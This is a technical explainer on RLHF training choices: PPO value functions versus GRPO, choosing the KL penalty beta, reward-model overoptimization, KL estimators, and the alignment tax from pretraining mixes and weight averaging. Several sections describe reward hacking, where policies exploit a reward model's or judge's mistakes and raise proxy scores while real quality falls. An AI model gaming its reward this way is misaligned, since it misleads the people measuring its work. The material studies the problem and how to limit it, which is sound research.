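Many developers have since dropped the value function. According to *Le Critique* (2026), they wanted to avoid maintaining another model, and methods without a value function often do better than methods with a poorly fitted one. The best-known of these methods, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage.

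Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. "Critic" is another name for the value function. Which method did better depended on the number of responses per update. For a 3B model trained on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO at 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. For a 4B model trained on computer terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal result is less certain because it comes from one training run per setting.

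Wei and colleagues explain this pattern with two quantities. One, c, measures how closely a method's average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 meaning exactly. The other, ν, measures how noisy the updates are. With B responses per update, the expected agreement with the ideal direction is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 500, while GRPO has a c of 0.95 and a ν of 4,000. With 64 responses, PPO's agreement is 0.27 and GRPO's is 0.12. They are equal at about 8,000 responses. With 65,536, there is almost no noise, and GRPO's agreement is 0.92 while PPO's is 0.80. In a simulated running task, the researchers measured c and ν and found that the formula closely predicted the actual agreement. The noise also grew with the length of the task, which helps to explain why GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO on longer tasks.

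A value function can also save computation when batches are small. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update did as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 processor-hours instead of 342. But with 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO's results with 18% to 29% less computation.

PPO's results also depend on how heavily it relies on the value function. Wei and colleagues raised λ for longer responses so that the final reward kept a minimum weight in the first token's estimate. When that minimum was about 0.005%, GRPO overtook PPO on mathematics from 1,024 responses upward. When it was 14% or 51%, the two methods ended with equal results. A fixed λ of 0.95 would give the final reward a weight of 0.6% in a 100-token response, which is closer to the 0.005% setting, where PPO fell behind.

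Each InstructGPT update used 64 responses. At that size in the mathematics experiment, even the version of PPO that relied least on the value function outperformed GRPO, which suggests that OpenAI's value function was worth having. The comparison is loose because Wei and colleagues rewarded correct answers and gave their value function the reference answer during training, whereas OpenAI used a learned reward model and had no reference answers for its customers' prompts.

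The value function also has to be accurate enough to be useful. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes value flattening, in which the value function distinguishes better responses from worse ones but misses changes within a response. PPO then gets a useful baseline for each response but no indication of which tokens mattered, even though identifying those tokens was the reason for estimating a value at every token. A baseline may still be most of what PPO needs. In Wei and colleagues' simulated control tasks, versions of PPO that used the value function only as a baseline did almost exactly as well as those that relied on it slightly more.

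Newer projects put more effort into training the value function. *T1* (2026), which also covers terminal tasks, trained it for a full pass over the task set before making any lasting change to the policy, and gave it a learning rate 15 times the policy's. In test runs with a 27B model, raising the value function's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's moved its explained variance, a measure of how well it predicts returns, from −39 to 0.11. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In InstructGPT, the value function's learning rate was at most 3.5 times the policy's for the two smaller sizes and about twice the policy's at 175B. It may have needed less extra training because it began as a trained reward model.

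*Le Critique* reports better training on several reasoning tasks when the value function can see a reference solution, or other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares the usual kind of value function, which outputs a number directly, with one that generates text before giving its estimate. The second kind was more accurate after long training. Both kinds needed fewer samples than methods without a value function. Using the average reward of eight responses as the prediction for every point in a response was a poor approximation.

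Fewer studies examine value functions in training on human preferences, which is closer to OpenAI's case. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model partway through and reset the value function each time. Results were better with more PPO updates before retraining, and the paper suspects that the value function was inaccurate early on. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) suggests avoiding this early stage by training the value function in advance. It argues that the comparisons from phase two already contain everything needed to do so, because phase three collects no new human judgments. Its method trains the value function directly on those comparisons and freezes it before the policy starts to learn. But the value of an unfinished response also depends on how the policy would complete it, which changes during training.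 A frozen value function can't follow those changes, whereas InstructGPT's was updated alongside the policy in every minibatch.

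## Setting the KL penalty

In phase three, the policy earns the reward model's score but pays for moving away from the reference model, and beta sets the price. For a policy π, training tries to maximize

J(π) = average score − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and the average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The final version of InstructGPT also had a term for pretraining text.

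### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes J has an exact formula. Give each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is its score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting this for the score in J leaves

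J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π equals π*.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores one unit higher than another, its odds relative to the other are exp(1/β) times what they were under the reference model.

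| Beta | Odds multiplied by | Better response, starting from 50% | Reward lost for 10 nats of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 62% | 20 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Over 99.99% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | Almost 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost 100% | 0.2 |

If two responses differ by 1 in reward and the starting model is equally likely to write either, then with beta at 1 the policy that maximizes the penalized reward would write the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. The reward model predicts that labelers would choose that response at the same rate. With a much smaller beta, the policy would write it almost every time, even though the predicted preference is still 73%.

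A low beta is dangerous when a score is wrong. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one odd response a score one unit higher than all the others, which score the same, and the reference model would write that response one time in a billion. With beta at 1, the best policy would write it about three times in a billion, but with beta at 0.02 it would write almost nothing else. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar point about strong optimization in general: a few rare responses with extreme scores can decide which way the policy's behavior shifts.

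### Variety and familiar responses

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied and to keep them similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

Variety matters because the reward alone often can't distinguish a varied policy from a repetitive one. Suppose a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A policy that always writes the same correct solution and a policy that varies among a hundred correct solutions both earn an average of 1. Under the formula above, responses with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so even a tiny penalty singles out the varied policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends thinking of the penalized objective as matching a target distribution, rather than as maximizing reward with a penalty.

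### How weak a beta of 0.02 is

With beta at OpenAI's setting of 0.02, a one-unit gain in score offsets 50 nats of drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the drift from writing n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one as log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces only about 10 nats of drift. The penalty for that drift would be 0.2 units of reward, a gap at which labelers would prefer the better response just 55% of the time.

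InstructGPT can't have come close to π*, which would write almost only the highest-scoring text the reference model could produce. The short run of 4,000 updates and the small learning rates probably did much to keep the policy from getting there. This is an inference from the settings, since OpenAI did not publish how far its policies drifted.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different values of beta, with pretraining text in the updates, people's ratings were highest at around 0.01 to 0.02. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results. The poor result at 0, which removes the penalty, suggests that short training was not enough on its own.

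Even a penalty this weak can matter, because PPO can move the policy very far from the reference model. One of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policies reached a KL divergence of 250, although its summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens. That is more than 5 nats per token, so the policy typically made each token over 150 times as probable as the reference model did. With beta at 0.02, a divergence that large would reduce the reward by 5 units.

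It is useful to compare beta with how much PPO gains from one more nat of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's score eventually rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the score were 0.3 · √KL, where 0.3 is a made-up slope, an extra nat would add 0.15/√KL. Once this fell to beta, at a KL of (0.15/β)², further drift would no longer raise the score by more than the penalty.

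| Beta | KL at which drift stops paying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 225 |
| 0 | Never |

The pattern fits OpenAI's ratings, since a beta of 2 would prevent almost all learning and a beta of 0 would leave only the length of the run to limit the drift. The inference about short training is therefore only partly right, because the penalty can limit a policy that gains little reward per nat of KL divergence, even though it is far too weak to keep the best possible policy near the reference model.

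*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values of beta, and the middle one again did best. After three rounds of training, a beta of 0.03 gave the strongest results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The larger value held the policy back, and the smaller one made its gains less stable. The paper used a different training method from InstructGPT, so the similarity between 0.03 and InstructGPT's 0.02 may be a coincidence.

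### When a higher score means a worse response

Stiennon and colleagues showed that optimizing a policy too far against a reward model makes its outputs worse. They trained summarization policies with a range of betas against an early version of their reward model, then had labelers compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people. The summaries improved when the policy moved a little way from the supervised model. With more optimization, labelers' preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

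This also happened without a learned reward. When the researchers optimized ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models and at a much lower level.

Measuring this decline precisely takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they ran PPO against each proxy, usually without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

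The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this curve fitted the change:

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a reflects how much the policy gains early on, and b how strongly overoptimization counteracts those gains. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With made-up values of 0.5 for a and 0.2 for b, the curve looks like this:

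| KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.90 (the peak) |
| 80 | 0.55 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
| 250 | −0.82 |

At a KL of 148, the policy is no better than when it started, even though the proxy's score may still be climbing.

Larger proxies had a lower b but nearly the same a. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a KL of 20 to a KL of 106. Drift that is safe with one reward model can therefore be much too large with another, which is a good reason not to copy beta from a different project.

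Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. This gives some support to OpenAI's use of one beta for all three sizes of InstructGPT, although the largest was far bigger than any model in this test.

Gao and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap between proxy and gold scores. Some of a high proxy score is noise, which makes the true gain smaller than it appears but doesn't make the policy worse. The decline in the gold score probably comes from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, the researchers had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

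Their curve also gives an estimate of how much collecting fresh comparisons helps. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be b · d · log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

Unlike a group of people, the gold model always gives the same response the same score. It also came from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they may share some of its mistakes. The experiment leaves out cases where labelers choose a response that only looks good.

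### Why the penalty helped in one test but not in another

Gao and colleagues also tested several strengths of the KL penalty, with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy's score at a given KL but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to other settings.

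A beta of 0 did badly in OpenAI's ratings, but this is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result if beta mainly determines how far a policy drifts from the reference model in a run of fixed length. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had drifted equally far. OpenAI trained its policies for 256,000 episodes, so policies with different betas would have finished at different distances. On the curve above, a run with no penalty might pass the peak and end up on the way down, while a beta of 2 would keep it near zero distance.

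On this account, a developer who could measure true quality throughout training could omit the penalty and keep the best version of the policy. OpenAI had to pay people for such measurements, so it made sense to use a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far between measurements.

This account is incomplete. The gold score is an average over responses, so it doesn't measure variety, and preserving variety is the first of the two reasons for the penalty. OpenAI's runs also included pretraining text, which could have changed the effect of beta. PPO also slows the drift by limiting each update, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why these limits seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

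### How much drift the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should remain reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times was less effective than training on four times as many. They did not find a simple formula for the effect of adding data.

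Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They model choosing a response as picking from many candidates whose true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the policy may drift by K nats and the reward model learned from M comparisons, the average gain in true score is at most

σ · √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to use it. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

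They tested this with a 70B reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B weights, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxies were used to choose among as many as 8,192 responses. The best gold score for the smallest proxy closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. Growth proportional to M fitted much worse, at 0.571. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

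InstructGPT's rankings contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. With p at its maximum of 1, the formula gives a useful drift of at most 13 to 15 nats. The real figure would be lower because no response is relevant to every prompt and comparisons from the same ranking overlap.

This is not a target for PPO, however, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train any policies. Gao and colleagues found that choosing the best of n responses yields much more improvement per nat than PPO does, so they advise against using KL to compare methods. The growth rate is more useful. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 more nats. Going from 200,000 comparisons to 2 million would raise the limit on the gain by about 9%, so a large new batch of labels is a poor reason to cut beta drastically.

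### Estimating the penalty without reversing it

All of this assumes that the program calculates the penalty correctly. A log-ratio estimates the KL divergence from a single sample, and it can be negative even though the divergence can't. In the earlier "yes" or "no" example, the log-ratios were +0.59 and −1.61, and they averaged 0.37 when weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the average over thousands of responses stays negative, the policy is probably not sampling from the probabilities used in the calculation, perhaps because sampling uses a different temperature.

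To avoid negative values, many programs use an estimate called K3 instead of the plain log-ratio, K1. If q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, K3 is q − 1 − log q. In the example, K3 is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no", and again averages 0.37. It usually varies less from sample to sample than K1.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that a KL estimate with the right average can still train the policy wrongly, depending on whether it is put in the reward or the loss. OpenAI subtracted the log-ratio from the reward at each token, treating it as a fixed number. GRPO made it common to put the estimate in the loss instead and differentiate it directly, which ignores how changing the policy also changes which responses it generates.

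In the "yes" or "no" example, a small rise in the log-odds of "yes" increases the KL divergence by 0.20 times that amount, so the penalty should push the log-odds down with a strength of 0.20. The table compares this with the average push from each method and with the results when Shah and colleagues trained language models.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Downward push in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
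| K1, the log-ratio | Reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| K1, the log-ratio | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.20 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 0.40 | Stable |

Only OpenAI's method pushes the policy in the right direction with the right strength. Putting the log-ratio in the loss adds noise but, on average, does not restrain the policy. Putting K3 in the reward reverses the penalty in this example. It penalizes "no" most, which the policy has already made too rare, so training makes it rarer still. Putting K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction but with the wrong strength because, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows, it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with policy and reference swapped.

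Shah and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model on mathematics problems. Methods that gave the penalty the correct gradient on average had better results in mathematics and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. With the log-ratio in the loss, the Llama model's training became unstable at three of the four betas they tried. These runs rewarded correct answers rather than human preferences, but the error is in how the penalty's gradient is derived and would be the same with a reward model.

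K2, which is half the square of the log-ratio, has the opposite problem from K1 when used in the loss. Its average is wrong, at 0.29 in the example, but its gradient is correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a way to combine K3's value with K2's gradient. It also notes that all these estimates become biased when the responses come from an older version of the policy. In InstructGPT, that bias was probably small, because each batch of responses was used for only eight updates.

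Some programs also cap extreme log-ratios, since a single very improbable token can outweigh all the others. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that a low cap reduces noise but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more samples don't remove.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, and has no KL term. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

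The change makes sense because a program that compares an answer with the correct one is no less accurate when the writing is unfamiliar. This removes the second of Stiennon and colleagues' reasons for the penalty. The first remains, since a policy can get the maximum score with very little variety in its answers. Automatic checks can also fail because their rules often reward an answer's format as well as its correctness, and Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy can focus too much on the format.

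InstructGPT's rewards came from a learned model, which makes the case for some restraint much stronger, but it is disputed whether a KL penalty is the right restraint. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty only narrows the set of policies being searched. Training still maximizes the same faulty score within that set, so the paper favors correcting the score itself.

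Ackermann and colleagues restrain the policy differently, by penalizing the size of the gradient, the slope that training follows. They argue that when a policy exploits a reward model's mistake, small changes to a response would often change its score greatly. The penalty steers the policy toward responses with more stable scores. In one run, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with another model judging its answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this. It also beat the KL penalty in training on human preferences, with a GPT model judging the results. But the supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than words, and a reward model can also be wrong where its scores change little across a wide range of responses.

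A simpler change is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If training reached the exact optimum before each replacement, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(k · score/β), the same as a single round with β/k in place of β. Real training never reaches that optimum, so the results can differ, and Ackermann and colleagues found that replacing the reference led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. The two KL penalties that He and colleagues combined are together equal to one penalty against a blend of the initial and current policies, so their reference also moves during training.

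### Choosing a value

OpenAI's 0.02 is a reasonable first guess for a similar reward model, but its meaning depends on the scale of the scores and the quality of the reward model. The evidence above supports the following procedure:

1. Score several of the supervised model's responses to each prompt and note the typical spread. Divide that spread by beta to see how many nats of drift it would pay for.
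2. Train with several betas that differ by factors of two or three, such as 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and include one run at 0. Keep everything else the same, and save the policy at regular intervals.
3. For each saved policy, record the reward model's score before the penalty, the average KL per response, response length and some measure of variety.
4. Have people compare each policy's responses with the supervised model's on prompts that neither has trained on. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, can screen the policies first, but it may share the first one's mistakes.
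5. Plot the reward model's score and the human preference rate against the square root of the KL, with one line for each beta.

If the human preference lines for different betas coincide, beta is only limiting the growth in KL, as it did for Gao and colleagues. The choice of beta then matters little as long as the run stops at the right point, though a beta that makes the policy settle near the peak leaves more room for error in when to stop. If one beta's line is higher than the others at the same KL, that beta is improving the policy in some other way and is the better choice.

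Another option is to choose a target for the drift, measured as KL, and adjust beta automatically during training to stay close to it. *ClaHF* (2026), which trains text classifiers, does this with a controller of the kind that Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019. The target doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but someone still has to choose it, and the same plot shows where it should be.

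Training should stop when human preference levels off or falls while the reward model's score continues to rise. A single low reading is not enough evidence, because with 400 comparisons the standard error of a preference rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be chance. If the next saved policy is no better, it makes sense to keep the earlier one.

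## Mixing in pretraining data to limit lost abilities

The KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely require. Ouyang and colleagues call the loss of such abilities during alignment training an alignment tax. OpenAI wanted to keep the tax low because a high one gives developers a reason to use unaligned models that are more capable. To reduce it, OpenAI used PPO-ptx, the version of phase three that mixes in pretraining text.

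### The losses at 175B

These are the scores of the largest models with no worked examples in the prompt, a condition known as zero-shot.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |

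SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP's questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one, and BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description.

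Supervised fine-tuning had already caused part of the loss. The supervised baseline was 6.6 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 11.7 below on DROP, but only 2.0 below on translation. These figures don't show exactly how much damage PPO added, because the PPO policies did not start from this baseline. The 1.3B model that PPO started from scored above GPT-3 on both reading tests.

PPO-ptx recovered 78% of the performance that PPO lost relative to GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. On HellaSwag, it scored higher than GPT-3.

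Some of the DROP loss may come from how the models phrase their answers rather than from lost ability. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A correct answer written as a full sentence loses points for the extra words. When the prompt included four worked passages to show the format, the supervised baseline scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. PPO still scored only 27.8, so format doesn't explain its whole loss. PPO-ptx reached 33.3 on DROP and matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8), but remained three points behind it on translation.

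### The added term

PPO-ptx maximizes

average of {r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]} + γ · average of log π(z).

The first average is the penalized reward described earlier, taken over customers' prompts x and the policy's responses y. The second is the pretraining objective, taken over passages z drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The coefficient γ (gamma) sets the weight of the second average. OpenAI used γ = 27.8, and when γ is 0 the method is plain PPO.

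The program used eight pretraining passages for every episode, or about two million over the run. For each minibatch of 64 episodes, it computed the PPO gradient and then the gradient from 512 pretraining passages, multiplied the second by 27.8, and added the two before updating the weights. In a made-up example, the PPO gradient pushes a weight up by 0.60 and the pretraining gradient pushes it down by 0.01. Multiplying by 27.8 increases the downward push to 0.28, so the weight still goes up, but by about half as much. If the pretraining gradient were three times as large, the weight would go down.

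The effect of a gamma of 27.8 depends on the relative sizes of the pretraining and reward gradients, which vary with details such as whether the code sums or averages log probabilities over a passage. The number therefore doesn't mean that pretraining text mattered 28 times as much as reward, and anyone who copies it into different code may get a much stronger or weaker effect.

### What OpenAI's tests of the mix found

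OpenAI varied gamma on the 1.3B model and measured its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Values of 20 or more restored the lost performance. The reward on validation prompts fell as gamma rose, but human ratings hardly changed, and 27.8 worked well enough at all three sizes. At 1.3B, however, the recovery depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. With them, the final model scored 58.3 on SQuADv2, close to GPT-3's 58.9. Without them, it scored 45.5, almost the same as plain PPO's 45.4 and below GPT-3's 52.0.

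The researchers also varied the number of passages per episode while holding gamma constant. More passages give a less noisy estimate of the pretraining gradient.

| Passages per episode | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | The loss on pretraining text often rose during training |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without the mix |
| 32 | Human ratings looked better in preliminary tests, but training took several times longer |

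They chose eight passages as a compromise. If the passages are independent, using 32 only halves the noise but requires four times as much text.

A stronger KL penalty is simpler because it needs no extra data, and OpenAI tested one at 1.3B without the pretraining mix, using GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at a beta of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on responses to the training prompts, which were over 96% English. An update that makes the policy worse at translating French raises the penalty only if it also changes those responses. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

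*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on an early family of Alibaba's models, describes better results with the KL penalty. With Qwen's reward model, the penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, and the developers needed a pretraining term mainly for code and mathematics. Like OpenAI, they found that the term works only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. Too large a coefficient on the term interfered with learning from the reward model, and too small a one barely reduced the alignment tax.

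Longer training reduced the benefit of mixing in pretraining data. OpenAI trained the 1.3B model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. Its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The mix slows the loss of abilities, but a developer who doubles the length of phase three can't assume the same gamma will still be enough.

Mixing in pretraining data can also bring back behavior that the rest of the training had removed. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the 1.3B model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time with plain PPO and 29% with PPO-ptx. At 175B the drop was smaller, from 75% to 69%. The drop probably occurs because internet text contains many of these misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may make undesirable behavior more likely where the pretraining data contains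 it, and they suggest filtering out toxic text.

### Why Anthropic's larger models paid little tax

Anthropic trained its 2022 models without mixing in pretraining data and got very different results. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF caused a "severe" drop in small models' performance, but the 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot tests and did about as well as before when given worked examples. RLHF also improved the 52B model's Python programming, although the human feedback contained little code. The gain was modest, and adding a prompt to the original code model worked slightly better.

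In OpenAI's results, plain PPO lowered zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 6.6 points at 1.3B parameters, 11.2 at 6B and 20.6 at 175B. These figures don't fit the idea that larger models forget less when they learn something new, which Anthropic expected to be part of the explanation.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Most of Anthropic's were multiple-choice, where a model only has to rank the right answer highest. OpenAI's 175B PPO model also did fairly well on such tests. It improved at judging sentiment and whether one statement follows from another, and lost a little on HellaSwag. Its large losses were on translation and on questions it had to answer in its own words. TriviaQA, the one test where Anthropic's models did not improve, also asks for written answers. Anthropic did not report results for translation, SQuADv2 or DROP, so its models might have got worse on those too.

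Anthropic also notes that its 52B models wrote the responses people judged, so the feedback suited large models better than small ones. This may exaggerate the effect of size.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In recent experiments, reinforcement learning usually caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average change in accuracy on others, including mathematics and safety. The supervised models imitated correct answers from a larger model, while the reinforcement learning models were trained with GRPO and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

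| Task trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. The researchers attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, which are responses the model writes as it trains. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's existing responses more likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward text it would never have written. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones. This takes less compute than generating new answers for every update. A single set of answers written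 before training was not enough to limit forgetting in this way.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) connect forgetting to the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in 3B language models. They then worked out which perfectly accurate set of labels would keep the image model closest to the original. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended more on what the model learned than on the training algorithm.

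Other evidence suggests that KL is an incomplete explanation. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was slower than supervised fine-tuning but preserved more of a 3B model's internal circuits, and that KL alone didn't fully predict what the model forgot. OpenAI also failed to fix the alignment tax with a beta of 2.0.

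InstructGPT looks like an exception to the general finding. Its PPO model learned from its own responses, yet at 175B it scored below the supervised baseline on all four tests in the table above. This may be because of the reward. When the reward is for correct answers, the policy changes little once it gets them right, but a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores for changes in style and length, so the policy keeps changing. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following in reasoning models after further reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence about training on human preferences.

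In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues had a 3B model repeatedly write several responses to each prompt and train on the one a reward model scored highest. Translation and reading comprehension declined steadily as the reward rose, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Training on a model's own responses (on-policy data) therefore doesn't prevent an alignment tax by itself.

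### Averaging weights and replaying less data

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced the tax, but also the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others:

averaged weight = α · (weight after RLHF) + (1 − α) · (weight before RLHF).

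If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.60 after, an α of 0.2 sets it to 0.52. The researchers recommend 0.2, but trying several values is easy because averaging requires no further training. In PPO, the program already has both sets of weights, one in the policy and the other in the reference model.

Using a different α for each third of the network's layers improved the results. With an average α of 0.2, this raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, an openly available model, from 8.1% to 9.3% in a comparison judged by GPT-4. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, but averaging did not eliminate the tax.

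Averaging a tuned model's weights with those of the pretrained model may help with losses that accuracy tests don't measure. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) finds that models become worse calibrated after instruction tuning, so their confidence no longer matches how often they are right. Averaging the weights restored calibration while keeping or improving accuracy.

Lin and colleagues also tried replay, which means training on old data alongside new data. Even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, replay did worse than model averaging on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. PPO-ptx used twice that ratio and a different training method, so this isn't a direct test of it.

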